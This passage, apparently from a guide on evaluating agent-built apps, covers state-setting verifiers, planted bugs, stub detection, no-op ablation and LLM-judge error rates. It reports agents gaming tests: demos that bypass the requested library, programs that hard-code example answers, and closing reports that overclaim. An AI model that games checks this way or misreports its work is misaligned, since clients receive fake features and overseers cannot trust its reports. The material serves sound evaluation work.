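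Even so, playing seems to find faults that other checks miss. Huang and colleagues built a system in which one agent writes a game and another plays it and reports what went wrong. Its games met 66.8 per cent of their criteria, compared with 52.2 per cent for an existing system that repeatedly built, ran and inspected its work but never played it. The playing agent didn't know the criteria, and a separate model did the final scoring, so the improvement didn't come from tuning the games to the test. Some of the improvement may come from the new system's memory of earlier tasks.

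### Starting in the middle

An evaluator with access to the code can reach level seven more quickly by setting the game's state directly, as *GameGen-Verifier* (Jia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) does. To check a fight with a powerful enemy, it places the player and the enemy in the right room, gives each the right amount of health, and starts the game from there.

The method splits the description of the game into small claims of the form (*P*, **a**, *Q*). *P* is a situation, **a** is a short series of actions, and *Q* is what should happen as a result. An AI agent reads the code to find out how the game stores its state, sets up *P* in a running copy of the game and carries out **a**. A second model looks at screenshots and the game's internal data to decide whether *Q* happened. The claims don't depend on one another, so many can be tested at once in separate copies.

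The same form suits the dental app's reminder emails:

- *P*: a patient has an appointment at 10:00 tomorrow, and the app's clock shows 9:59 today;
- **a**: the clock moves forward two minutes;
- *Q*: the test mailbox contains one reminder, addressed to that patient.

Jia and colleagues tested their method, which sets the game's state directly, on 100 games and compared its verdicts with the majority verdicts of three expert players. The method matched the experts on 92.2 per cent of the elements in the games' descriptions. An agent that had to play its way to each situation matched them on only 58.8 per cent, even with a checklist that forced it to continue until it had covered everything. Without the checklist, it matched them on about 1 per cent, because it usually checked a few easy things and stopped. The direct method was also up to 16.6 times faster.

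The 92.2 per cent agreement with the experts is less impressive than it looks, because the method passes anything it hasn't shown to be wrong. It never failed an element that the experts had passed, so all its errors were false acceptances, which made up 7.8 per cent of all verdicts and 8.8 per cent of its passes. If these are simple averages over all the elements, the method passed 0.078 / 0.088, or about 89 per cent, of them, and the experts passed about 81 per cent. A program that passed every element would therefore have agreed with the experts about 81 per cent of the time. The method failed about 11 per cent of the elements, all of them among the 19 per cent that the experts failed, so it caught roughly six in ten of the real failures.

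Some of the missed failures must come from claims that the program never extracted from the description. Starting a test in the middle also risks leaving the way there untested. The fight may work perfectly while a locked door keeps every player out of the room. If the evaluator puts tomorrow's appointment straight into the dental app's database, the reminder may arrive even though the booking page never saves anything. So at least one test of each important feature should begin where a real user would.

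### What people still have to judge

The studies give a fairly consistent picture of how often automated testers agree with people:

| Judgement | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Does this step work in a web app? (Tran and colleagues) | 86.4% |
| Does this game meet one criterion? (Huang and colleagues) | 87.9% |
| Is this game usable? (You and colleagues) | 85.0% |
| Is this game excellent, usable or unusable? (You and colleagues) | 50.0% |
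| Does this game meet one element of its description? (Jia and colleagues) | 92.2% |

In the study by Huang and colleagues, two people agreed with each other on 91.4 per cent of the criteria, only a few percentage points above the agent's agreement with people. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was 0.66 between the agent and people and 0.68 between people. A well-chosen agent is therefore nearly as good as another human tester on narrow questions about whether something works, but this does not extend to judgements of overall quality.

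In Chen and colleagues' study, a program scored what the games contained, and people scored how the games looked and how they felt to play.

After all 15 models had built a game, an AI agent listed the events in every version. People then turned the combined list into a single set of criteria for what the game should contain, divided into core events and bonuses. For the number puzzle *2048*, the core events include merging equal tiles, and the bonuses include touchscreen controls. The testing program then inserted small pieces of code into each running game and simulated a player's actions to check whether the events took place.

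A pooled list gives credit for good ideas that the person who wrote the request didn't have. But it depends on which models contributed, and it may omit anything they all left out. It also can't be finalized before anyone sees the software, so it would be a poor source of must-haves for the dental practice. It could be a decent source of desirable extras if the practice had several versions of the app to choose from.

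Models whose games contained more also tended to get better human scores for looks and feel, with a correlation of 0.898 across the 15 models. Human scores are still necessary, because the correlation compares averages over 97 games and is weak evidence about any one game, and because the two kinds of score don't always rise together. Claude Opus 5 scored 22.4 points higher than Opus 4.8 for bonus content, but only 0.4 points higher for the experience of playing. Claude Fable 5's games had less content than Opus 5's and were slightly better to play.

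Luo and colleagues say that their benchmark doesn't measure whether a game is fun. They compared their automated judge with people on a small set of games from three genres. When the judge scored the same recordings ten times, its results hardly changed. But it scored depth of content about 5 points higher than people did and art 6 points higher, while scoring functional visuals 6 points lower. Because a stable score can still be wrong, repeating an automated judgement doesn't replace asking a person.

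A booking app has to be bearable to use, even if it isn't fun. The evaluator can ask three patients, at least one of them elderly, to book a check-up on their own phones without help, and watch where they hesitate. A receptionist can spend half an hour working through a simulated Monday morning, with some patients phoning to move appointments while others wait at the desk. An agent could complete the same tasks and report that every button works, but it wouldn't get frustrated if moving one appointment took nine clicks.

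### Planting bugs to test the tester

Suppose testing has finished and found nine bugs, and the practice wants to know how many are left. The evaluator can estimate this by having a colleague plant some bugs in a copy of the app before testing starts, without telling the tester what they are. One planted bug might send reminders 24 days before the appointment instead of 24 hours. Another might show the wrong dentist's name on the confirmation page.

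If the tester finds 15 of 20 planted bugs, the tester's success rate is 75 per cent. If real bugs are equally hard to find, the nine real ones are also about 75 per cent of the total *N*, so

*N* = 9 × 20/15 = 12.

About three real bugs probably remain. This estimate is rough because 20 planted bugs are a small sample. A tester who finds 15 of the 20 might have a true success rate between 51 and 91 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval), which implies 10 to 18 real bugs in total.

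The assumption that planted and real bugs are equally hard to find matters even more. Planted bugs are often easier to find, because people tend to plant obvious ones. If the tester finds real bugs only half as often as planted ones, the total is 24 and 15 remain. Planted bugs also tend to be small changes to working software, whereas an agent's real faults include whole features that it never connected. The evaluator can make the estimate more realistic by copying faults from other agent-built apps, such as double bookings that occur only when two patients act at once.

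To test agents, Chen and colleagues planted 19 to 27 bugs in each of 50 levels from unpublished games that people had checked thoroughly. The bugs came from a list of 61 types that professional game developers had compiled from experience. The researchers kept the exact edit that would undo each bug and made sure that no bug hid another. Planting bugs in a dental app requires the same precaution, because a bug that stops the booking page from loading would hide any bugs that appear only after it loads.

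Agents then had to repair the games, once with a full list of the bugs and once with most of them left out. All 17 models did worse without the full list. The average drop was 7.6 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and 32.8 for Hy3, the weakest model on this measure.

Failing to notice bugs was only part of the reason. Some agents found a fault and left it alone because it wasn't on the list. In one game, Claude Opus 4.8 decided that several of the planted bugs were deliberate design choices. A testing agent could similarly accept a 30-minute root canal in the dental app as the practice's normal policy. It therefore needs the list of criteria as well as the app. The evaluator should also ask it to report anything that looks odd, even if it might be intentional, and let the receptionist decide whether it is.

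## Finding stubs and faked features

A receptionist opens the dental app and sees "Reminder sent" beside each of tomorrow's appointments, but can't tell from the page whether any email went out. A feature may appear to work because its output is fixed, simulated or produced outside the code the client asked for. The evaluator has to find such features without mistaking a reasonable design choice for a fake.

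### Seven ways a feature can be missing

Each row below gives an example from a booking app, a check that should expose the problem, and an innocent explanation to rule out.

| Problem | Example | Check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty function | "Cancel" runs a function that contains no code. | Search the code for empty functions and words like "TODO", then try the feature. | The framework requires the function, but this app has nothing to do there. |
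| Fixed return value | The free times are always 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00. | Change the inputs: book 10:00, then try another day. | The value really is constant, like the practice's opening hours. |
| Sample data instead of a database | The schedule lists invented patients and loses new bookings. | Add a booking, restart the server, reload the page and sign in as a second user. | The invented patients are examples stored in a real database. |
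| Error reported as success | The app says "Booked" when it could not save the booking. | Disconnect the database and try to book. | The app has stored the booking elsewhere and will retry. |
| Control connected to nothing | The "Move" button does nothing. | Press it while watching network requests and stored data. | The button works only after the user selects an appointment. |
| Working code that nothing calls | The app has a good check for overlapping appointments, but the booking page never uses it. | Search for calls to the code, then disable it and rerun the tests. | The framework calls the code automatically, so a text search finds no call. |
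| Behaviour in a demo | The practice wanted a booking form for its own website, but only the demo page can save a booking. | Put the form on a new page, or disable its code and rerun the demo. | The client asked only for a demo. |

To check that an app stores its data properly, the evaluator should restart the server and then look for the appointment from another device. Reloading the page only exposes bookings held in the page's memory, which disappear. Bookings held in the server's memory are lost only when the server restarts. Those held in the patient's own browser survive both a reload and a restart, but the receptionist never sees them.

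Controls that do nothing seem to be common. *VISTA* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build apps from visual designs, evaluated 12 systems. In 90.1 per cent of the web apps it scored, at least one control produced no response that an automatic probe could detect. A large app counts even if only one control does nothing, and the probe may have missed some responses, so the figure doesn't show that most of these apps were largely fake.

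Missing databases may be less of a problem. *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs* (2026) studied the coding tools Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf and found that the part of the app that stores data always matched the specification. The tests the tools wrote were among the weakest parts.

Sample data and stubs may also be what somebody asked for. *FullStack-Agent* (2026), a system for building web apps, instructs its agent to put demonstration data in the database. *WebCoderBench* (2026) instructs agents that they don't need a database and should simulate one with mock data. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which provides imitations of well-known apps for training AI agents, uses stubs for payments and push notifications so that the apps can run without a network.

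If the dental app came with a note saying "Reminders are simulated because I have no mail password", the agent would have been honest about the stub. The app would still fail the must-have for reminders, since patients would receive none, but the evaluator would have less reason to distrust its other features.

### No-op ablation

A text search can find a careless stub, but it can't easily show whether a long, sensible-looking function contributes anything. No-op ablation tests this by replacing the function with one that does nothing:

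1. Run the tests for the feature and record the results.
2. Remove the function's contents, but keep its name and inputs so that the program still starts.
3. Run the same tests again and compare.
4. Restore the original code.

If a function returns a value, its replacement must too, and a single fixed value might happen to be the right one. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016), an early study of the method, therefore tried two replacements for functions that return simple values or text. If either one makes a test fail, the tests depend on the function. For a function that decides whether an appointment time is free, the evaluator would try "always yes" and then "always no".

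A changed result shows that something depended on the function, but removing a working function can also leave the result unchanged. In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) give the example of a list that increases its version number whenever someone adds an item. The only test checks the list's length, so it still passes after the code that increases the version number is removed, even though that code ran and worked correctly.

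Years before today's coding agents, Vera-Pérez and colleagues analysed 21 open-source Java projects with more than 28,000 functions in total. Every project had functions that the tests ran but whose removal made no test fail. When the researchers went through 101 of these functions with the developers of three projects, the developers thought only 30 were worth the effort of better tests. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) cites a separate study of 19 projects in which the median share of such functions was 10.1 per cent.

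If ablating a function changes nothing, the evaluator should restore it, add a line that logs each time it runs, and use the feature. If nothing appears in the log, the app doesn't use the function in that situation, though it may be a backup for rare cases. If an entry appears, the function runs, but either it has no effect or the tests don't check its effect.

### Building to the Test

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) used no-op ablation to check whether agents had delivered what was requested. The three Microsoft researchers asked agents to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, the company's collection of interface components. The original uses the web framework React, and the agents had to reproduce it for another framework, Angular, as a library that programmers could reuse in their own apps. The instructions explicitly asked for reusable building blocks,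 not large demos.

The original table works, so the new one can be checked against it. Ma and colleagues wrote 222 tests that operate the table in a browser, and the original passes all of them. But a library has no page of its own, so the tests need a small demo app that displays the table. The demo should get its behaviour from the library. If it sorts rows with its own code, the tests pass even if the library can't sort.

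Both agents used GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5. Each attempted the task nine times: three without the tests, three with the tests and a warning to use them only as an aid, and three with the tests but no warning. Agents with access could run the tests and see each test's name and result, but could not read the test code.

Ma and colleagues then examined the code for selecting rows, sorting them, resizing columns and navigating with the keyboard. They recorded a bypass if the demo performed one of these functions itself, whether the library had an unused version or none at all:

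| Model | Access to tests | Scores out of 222 | Runs with a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | With warning | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Without warning | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

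Without access to the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries. Of the 12 runs with access, 11 scored 221 or 222, but in seven the demo bypassed some or all of the library. The other run scored 161. Its agent looked up how to run the tests but never ran them, and it delivered a library without a demo.

In the seven runs with a bypass, 12 functions were present in the library but unused, and eight were missing from it. One GPT-5.5 agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. In its closing message, the agent overclaimed by listing "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing".

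The column-resizing ablation shows the difference between a demo that bypasses the library and one that uses it. One GPT-5.5 run and one Claude run had each passed all 29 resizing tests. Ma and colleagues then disabled the library code that sets a column's width in both versions. The GPT-5.5 version still passed all 29 tests because its demo had its own resizing code. The Claude version failed 12 because its demo called the library.

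Disabling the other 11 unused functions also changed nothing. As controls, Ma and colleagues disabled two keyboard-navigation functions that the demos did use, and 15 tests failed in one case and seven in the other. Without these controls, an unchanged result could just mean that the tests were weak. The study has no such control for selecting or sorting, which account for nine of the 12 unused functions, but Ma and colleagues had also searched the demos' code and found that the demos never called the library for these functions.

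The comparison with the runs that had no tests is less even than the table suggests. According to Ma and colleagues, none of those six runs delivered a demo, although one agent's final message mentions one. The researchers wrote the demos themselves to score the libraries and made them use the library, so those demos could hardly have bypassed it. Even so, one of their demos accidentally supplied keyboard navigation that the library lacked, and the score fell from 170 to 148 when they removed it. One of the six libraries had no arrow-key navigation code, though the audit recorded no problem there.

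The agents' messages give mixed evidence about intent. One GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" and delivered a library with no code for selecting, sorting or resizing. But in their closing reports, agents described complete libraries, as though they had not noticed the gap. Ma and colleagues consider both dishonesty and incompetence possible. The warning may have helped Claude, which bypassed the library only in runs without the warning, but three runs per condition are too few to be sure.

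The study covers one task and two agents, so it shows that agents can satisfy the tests while bypassing the requested code, but not how often they do. How much harm this does depends on what was requested. A company that wanted to use the table in ten apps would have to write the missing parts again, but a client who wanted only one working page might not care which file sorts the rows.

### Hollow runtimes in AgentSWE

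Code can also be in the right place but do almost nothing when it runs. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports many examples from asking coding agents to build other AI agents. In ten "Creation" tasks, the coding agent starts with an empty folder and written requirements for a program, such as one that translates scientific papers or analyses databases. It can try its program on two example cases and receives scores and feedback. Six held-out cases then test the finished program, including on requirements that the examples don't cover.

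Five models attempted each task once, and their programs averaged 11.2 out of 100 on the held-out cases. In 11 of the 50 runs, the builder's final score on the examples was at least 90, but those 11 programs averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases.

One of them, which the model Qwen3.6 built to analyse databases, is 2,073 lines long and never calls the language model available to it. Instead, it looks for phrases from the two examples, such as "recognized net sales", and runs prewritten queries for those examples. It scored 96 at the end of development. On five of the six held-out cases, it stopped after a hundredth of a second with the message "Unknown case type: None", and on the sixth it looked for a table that did not exist. It uses the same trick as the SpecBench compiler that looked up stored answers, and changing one input exposes it.

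Wang and colleagues use the term "hollow runtimes" for code that looks complete but does no work when run. In the Creation tasks, the failure was usually obvious. Of 270 recorded held-out executions, 157 failed the basic validity checks, nearly all because the program stopped with an error or timed out.

Reading the code would have been a poor way to predict which programs would score zero on the held-out cases. A judge model that graded the code without running it gave those programs an average of 44.2 and the rest 45.8. These averages exclude Qwen3.6, whose programs did worst both when the judge read them and when they ran.

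An evaluator has to look at the contents of a program's output, because a program that finishes normally may have produced nothing. In the "Editing" tasks, agents add features to existing products. One product is OpenWiki, which writes documentation for software projects, and its new feature had to produce five categories of output. One agent's version ran without an error, passed the validity checks and marked its work complete, but four of the five categories were empty in every held-out case. In another product, OpenClaw, an agent's new code made 53 calls in one case. The product refused all of them, but the run still passed the validity checks.

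Agents delivered a changed product in 33 Editing runs, and in 28 of these some of the new features were missing, never used or only partly implemented. That category includes honest but unfinished work, so fewer than 28 runs may have contained faked features.

The fall from 90 or more to 9.9 doesn't prove fakery, for the same reasons that the gaps in SpecBench don't. Individual scores also vary a lot. In a separate experiment, the same agent built a program for one task three times and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5.

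Wang and colleagues told the builder to check its own work by writing additional test cases and running its program from start to finish, but this helped little. The average score for translating papers rose from 39.2 to 48.9, which is within the normal variation between runs, and the score for making presentations rose only from 29.6 to 31.2.

### Tests that cannot fail

A test that passes whether or not a feature works can hide any of these problems. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, checks for such tests when it asks agents to write tests for existing software. It runs the agent's tests on the working code, where they must pass, and again after replacing the relevant code with a stub, where they must fail.

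In one task, the code processes incoming email for a program called paperless-ngx, and the stub only returns 0. GPT-5.4 wrote a test using two messages that the program had already seen. The test checked that the function returned 0, made no calls and left both messages in the mailbox. Both the working code and the stub pass, because the program should do nothing with messages it has already seen. The reference tests use situations where something has to change. In one, the program must delete two of the three messages in the mailbox, and the stub fails because it leaves all three.

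In the tests that failed their check, Raghavendra and colleagues repeatedly found that the agents had covered many situations but checked the outcomes too weakly. The agents also seldom tested what the software should *not* do. A test of the dental app has the same weakness if it only checks that the "Move" button causes no error.

Tests can also lose their value because of mocks, which are stand-ins for things like a database or mail server. Mocks are often sensible because they make tests fast and repeatable, and keep them from emailing real patients. But if a test replaces the mail server with a mock that always returns "sent", the test can't show that the real server would accept the message.

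*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined more than 1.2 million sets of code changes from 2025. Agents added mocks in 36 per cent of their changes to tests, compared with 26 per cent of other changes to tests. This suggests that agents use mocks more readily, though they may also have worked on different kinds of code. The study detected mocks by looking for names such as "fake" or "stub" and did not judge whether each was necessary, so it does not show that agents use mocks wrongly.

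Even when a mock is necessary, the test using it needs to check the right things. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that charges a bank card and retries if the bank takes too long to respond. In the test, a mock bank fails to respond to the first request and approves the second. A faulty version of the program then sends a third request but still reports that the payment succeeded, so a test that checks only the final answer passes. Checking that the program sent exactly two requests catches the fault.

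Ning and colleagues had three coding agents fill in the mocks and related checks missing from 165 sets of tests. In the Python tasks, an average of 86 per cent of the resulting test cases passed. But the agents' checks on the use of the mocks scored an average of only 45 out of 100 when compared with those in the reference tests. The comparison looks for matching details, so it may penalise a few checks that were different but equally good. Even so, the result shows that a passing test can leave out much of what it should check.

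*Coding behavioral anti-patterns observed from composer2.5 implementation work*, a forum post by one user of a coding model, suggests asking whether the evidence for a claim could stay the same if the claim were false. This is only one person's account, but the question is worth asking about any passing test.

### The reminder that never left the server

The dental app had passed two tests of its reminders, one visible and one held-out. The evaluator wrote both before the test mailbox was ready, so the tests checked only that "Reminder sent" appeared on the staff schedule. The evaluator now repeats the check with the mailbox, using a patient with an appointment at 10:00 tomorrow. When the app's clock passes 10:00 today, the label appears, but the mailbox stays empty.

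The evaluator checks three innocent explanations for the missing email. The mailbox settings might be wrong, so the evaluator uses them to send an ordinary message from the server, and it arrives within seconds. The app might hold its messages and send them later, so the evaluator moves the clock forward to the time of the appointment, but still nothing arrives. Or the app might use an outside email company and ignore the test mailbox, so the evaluator repeats the test while recording every connection the server opens. The app opens none that could carry an email, so no message has left the server.

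The evaluator searches the code and finds a function called `sendReminder`. It looks complete, with code to write the message, find the patient's address and contact the mail server. When the evaluator disables it and reruns the two original tests, both still pass.

This ablation alone doesn't prove that the function is unused, because the tests check only the label and might have passed even if the app had been calling the function and sending emails. The evaluator therefore restores the function, adds a line that logs each call, and lets another reminder fall due. The log stays empty. A search for "Reminder sent" then leads to separate code that runs every hour, finds appointments less than 24 hours away and adds the label without calling `sendReminder`.

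The agent had therefore written a plausible sending function and a convincing label but never connected them. It may have planned to and forgotten. Either way, the app fails must-have 6, in addition to its failures on overlapping bookings and rescheduling, and one of its 34 passes on the held-out tests was undeserved.

The evaluator reports the fault and writes a new held-out test that checks the mailbox. After the agent's repair, the app calls the sending function and adds the label only when the mail server accepts the message. Running the old and new tests with and without the function gives these results:

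| Version of the app | Old test: label appears | New test: email arrives |
|---|---|---|
| As delivered | Pass | Fail |
| As delivered, sending function disabled | Pass | Fail |
| Repaired | Pass | Pass |
| Repaired, sending function disabled | Fail | Fail |

In the repaired app, disabling the function makes both tests fail, so the label and the email now depend on it. The evaluator should still test reminders for a second patient with a different address, in case the repair sends every message to the first patient's address.

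## Grading with rubrics and language-model judges

The repaired dental app sends reminder emails, and a test can check that one arrives. It is much harder to test whether a patient can understand it. An email that says "Appointment 4417, T-24h" would pass the arrival test but confuse nearly everyone. Thousands of other wordings would be fine, so the evaluator can't write down one expected text.

A rubric is useful when a request has many valid solutions, or when tests don't measure a quality that matters. It lists criteria, often with weights, and a person or a language model (an LLM judge) grades the work against them. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of software that works but still shouldn't ship. A password manager can have every requested feature but display the saved passwords in plain text. A stock-price dashboard can look finished when every price is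 simulated and the user hasn't been told.

### Writing criteria that a judge can apply

Suppose the evaluator's first draft of the list for the dental app contained this item: "Booking is user-friendly and handles errors well." One grader might fail the app over a cryptic error message, and another might pass it because nothing crashed. The item also combines two requirements. Before freezing the list, the evaluator replaces it with these:

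| Criterion | Severity | Evidence | Note for the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| If another patient takes the chosen time first, the page tells the patient that the booking failed. | Must-have | Screenshot from a session with two patients | Accept any wording a patient would understand. "Error 409" fails. |
| Before confirming, the patient can see the date and time of the appointment. | Must-have | Screenshot of the page with the "Book" button | The layout doesn't matter. |
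| After a failed booking, the patient can choose another time without retyping a phone number. | Desirable | Browser session | The form may stay filled in, or the app may take the number from an account. |
| Three patients who have never seen the app can each book a check-up without help. | Desirable | A person watches them | Don't give this one to a language model. |

Each criterion describes an outcome and leaves the method open. So does the sample criterion in Heiner and colleagues' paper, which covers a riskier request. A user wants the software to acknowledge incoming messages even when it has failed to process them, so that business partners stop resending them. This could lose the messages permanently. The agent passes if it prevents the loss in any way, or if it does as the user asked and warns about the danger. The note for the grader lists three acceptable designs and describes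 the one case that fails.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, discarded about 6 per cent of the criteria they had collected from other benchmarks because graders could not apply them reliably. Some depended on a subjective preference, combined several conditions or required information that was missing. For instance, a grader cannot check whether a report uses the "most up-to-date" information unless the criterion gives a date.

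Severity matters because a total score can hide a serious failure. If all 30 criteria for the dental app counted equally, an app whose only fault was showing patients each other's names would score 29 out of 30. To prevent this, the project fails if the app misses any of the 20 must-have criteria, whatever its total score.

The judge doesn't need to know which criteria are gates. In sudo L7, a program applies the severities after the judge has finished, so researchers can try a different pass rule without regrading. Hiding the severities may also stop a judge from grading a criterion too leniently because failing it would fail an otherwise good project.

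### sudo L7

sudo L7 is a benchmark from the company Surge AI. Each of its 60 tasks gives an agent an existing codebase and a short request, such as "Make this faster". Senior engineers wrote the tasks, each around a point where a leading model had failed, and 38 of them use private commercial code.

The benchmark doesn't use hidden unit tests to score agents because every valid solution would then have to pass the same test suite. Depending on the task, the right response may be a code change, a plan for releasing one, or an explanation of why the obvious change would cause a bigger problem. In 44 tasks, the evaluation program still runs tests or similar checks, but it passes the results to the judge as evidence instead of converting them into a score.

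There are 1,287 criteria, with a median of 22 per task. Of these, 374 are gates, and an attempt passes only if it fully meets every gate. More than half of the gates (203) cover something other than whether the code works. Many of these cover whether the agent checked its work, warned the user about a risk or reported truthfully what it had done. The judge, GPT-6 Sol, reads the agent's log, inspects and runs the code, and gives a verdict with evidence on every criterion.

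Some tasks test whether the agent notices a danger. One asks it to fix a typo in a configuration file, and the rubric checks whether it warns that deploying the fix could replace a load balancer, the component that spreads traffic across servers. Other tasks test whether the agent avoids building something unnecessary. In one, a user of a charity app asked for a way to split donations between organisations. The app could already do this, and Claude Opus 5.5 had come across the relevant code, but it still built a new feature, with 267 passing tests. Hidden tests of that feature would probably have passed too, even though it left the charity with two systems for the same job.

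The November 2026 leaderboard covers 19 models, each with three attempts per task. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2 per cent of its attempts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 50.6 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46.1 per cent. Three models followed at 31 to 34 per cent, and the other 13 passed at most 18.9 per cent. At a pass rate of 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is between 7 and 13 points, depending on how similar a model's three attempts at a task are. The top three are therefore clearly ahead of the bottom 13, but their order is uncertain. Since the tasks target known weaknesses, agents probably do better on everyday requests.

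To test whether a model could grade this kind of work, Heiner and colleagues compared three candidate judges with a software engineer on 293 verdicts from five tasks. The judges agreed with the engineer on 85 to 86 per cent of them, and a second engineer agreed on 85 per cent. All these figures are probably inflated, because both engineers saw the models' verdict before giving their own whenever the three models were unanimous. GPT-6 Sol, the judge that produces the leaderboard, was not among the three. In an internal comparison, it was rated about as good as the leading candidates and much cheaper, but the paper gives no agreement figure for it.

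Even 85 per cent agreement leaves a lot of room for error when one wrong verdict can fail an attempt. Tasks have about six gates on average. If disagreements are independent and equally likely at each gate, two engineers would agree on all six only about 38 per cent of the time (0.85⁶). They would agree more often on whether the attempt passed overall, because they could fail the same attempt for different reasons.

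### Trace2Eval and AgencyBench

*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 129 tasks from real users' sessions with coding agents. One agent analyses the delivered source code, and another runs the software, tries its controls and takes screenshots. A judge then uses this evidence to grade 11 qualities from 0 to 2. Seven grades rely on the source code, and the other four, such as whether the program runs and whether people can use its interface, also require evidence from running the software. The evaluation runs three times, with fresh evidence each time, and the final score uses the average grades.

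In one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the server functions and the code to call them, but left a placeholder where the pages should have been. The judge gave it 0 for both interaction and presentation.

But those two grades make up only 12.5 per cent of the total, so a program with no usable pages could still score 87.5 per cent if every other grade were perfect. The judge would presumably also mark it down for missing requirements, but Trace2Eval has no rule that would fail it outright.

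*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sets a pass mark of 60 per cent for each of its 138 tasks, which include games, web pages and research. Scripts grade whatever has a definite answer. For games and web pages, one model grades the code, another grades screenshots and recordings, and the score is the average of the two. A project that scores 10 out of 10 for its code and 2 out of 10 for its screenshots and recordings would therefore just pass. When an agent scores below the pass mark, a simulated user tells it which criteria it failed and why, and it tries again. This resembles a real client's feedback, but it reveals criteria that were previously hidden from the agent.

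Both papers compared their judges with people. In AgencyBench, Cohen's kappa between the judges' scores and those of human experts was 0.93 on 50 tasks. Shi and colleagues report that their judge agreed with a human reference 93.0 per cent of the time on whether a quality was at least partly acceptable, while human annotators agreed with it 92.9 per cent of the time. But on the full scale from 0 to 2, the judge's weighted average kappa with the reference was only 0.17, compared with 0.54 for the annotators. The reference favours the annotators, because the person who set it had read their grades. Even without the reference, though, the judge agreed less with the two annotators (kappa 0.14) than they did with each other (0.34).

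The criteria may explain part of the difference between the two benchmarks. Trace2Eval's criteria cover broad qualities such as readability, on which its two annotators agreed no better than chance, so a judge had no shared human standard to learn.

### How often judges are wrong

Peng and colleagues tested 18 models on narrower questions. For each of 2,458 criteria, people had decided whether a piece of AI-generated work met it, and the models had to reach the same verdict. The 843 coding criteria concern logs of an agent's actions, which average about 49,000 tokens (pieces of text). The models were scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often a judge passes work that meets a criterion and how often it fails work that doesn't.

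The best judge of coding work, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4 per cent, and the human annotators scored 90.5. On research reports, which are much shorter, the best judge scored 94.7. Real rubrics are probably harder to apply, because the test left out the ambiguous criteria. Newer models may have improved on these scores.

Some verdicts were wrong because the judge passed a response that met only part of a requirement. One agent, for example, had to keep its internal instructions secret. It rightly refused to reveal a password-like key but quoted the secret instruction as its reason, and the judge passed it because it had refused. Other verdicts were wrong because the judge added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. With the dental app, a judge could similarly pass a reminder that goes out at the wrong hour, or fail the app for not also sending a text message.

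Models with similar scores made different mistakes. On coding work, GPT-5.4 graded strictly and often treated optional conditions as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more likely to overlook a missing step. The three models' errors overlapped by only about 21 per cent on average.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives separate figures for the two kinds of error. Its agents write formal specifications, which state in precise logic which inputs a program must handle and which outputs are right. Tests then check each specification, and some of them use inputs that programming contestants devised to break one another's programs. One problem asks for pairs of numbers with no common factor. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6.

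The researchers then asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications:

| Result of the tests | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 336 correct specifications | 310 (92.3%) | 26 (7.7%) |
| 191 wrong specifications | 49 (25.7%) | 142 (74.3%) |

These rates come from formal specifications, not apps, but they can illustrate how such errors would affect a project. Suppose a judge with the same error rates grades the dental app's 20 must-haves, and the evaluator rechecks every failure by hand. Rechecking corrects the wrong failures but leaves the wrong passes in place, so an app with one broken must-have still passes on all 20 in 26 per cent of cases. If the judge's errors are independent, an app with two broken must-haves does so in 6.6 per cent of cases (0.257²). The second figure could be higher in practice, because a single error about how appointments overlap may cause the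 judge to miss both faults.

Without the rechecking, wrong failures become the larger problem. A flawless app would pass all 20 must-haves only about 20 per cent of the time (0.923²⁰).

Other judges lean even further towards rejection. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a study by Mahmud in which 12 current models reviewed computer chip designs. They rejected between 2 and 59 per cent of the correct designs, but all but one missed at most 3.5 per cent of the faulty ones. Error rates depend on the judge and the material, so an evaluator has to measure them on work similar to what is being judged.

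### Correcting a pass rate

A researcher who knows a judge's error rates can correct its overall pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It uses two quantities:

- sensitivity is the share of met criteria that the judge passes;
- specificity is the share of unmet criteria that the judge fails.

The judge's passes consist of criteria that really are met and criteria that it passes by mistake. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, this means that

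observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge with the error rates from Verus-SpecGym grades many apps by two agents. It passes 90 per cent of the criteria for one agent and 45 per cent for the other. The corrected rates are

(0.90 + 0.743 − 1) / (0.923 + 0.743 − 1) = 0.643 / 0.666 ≈ 97%

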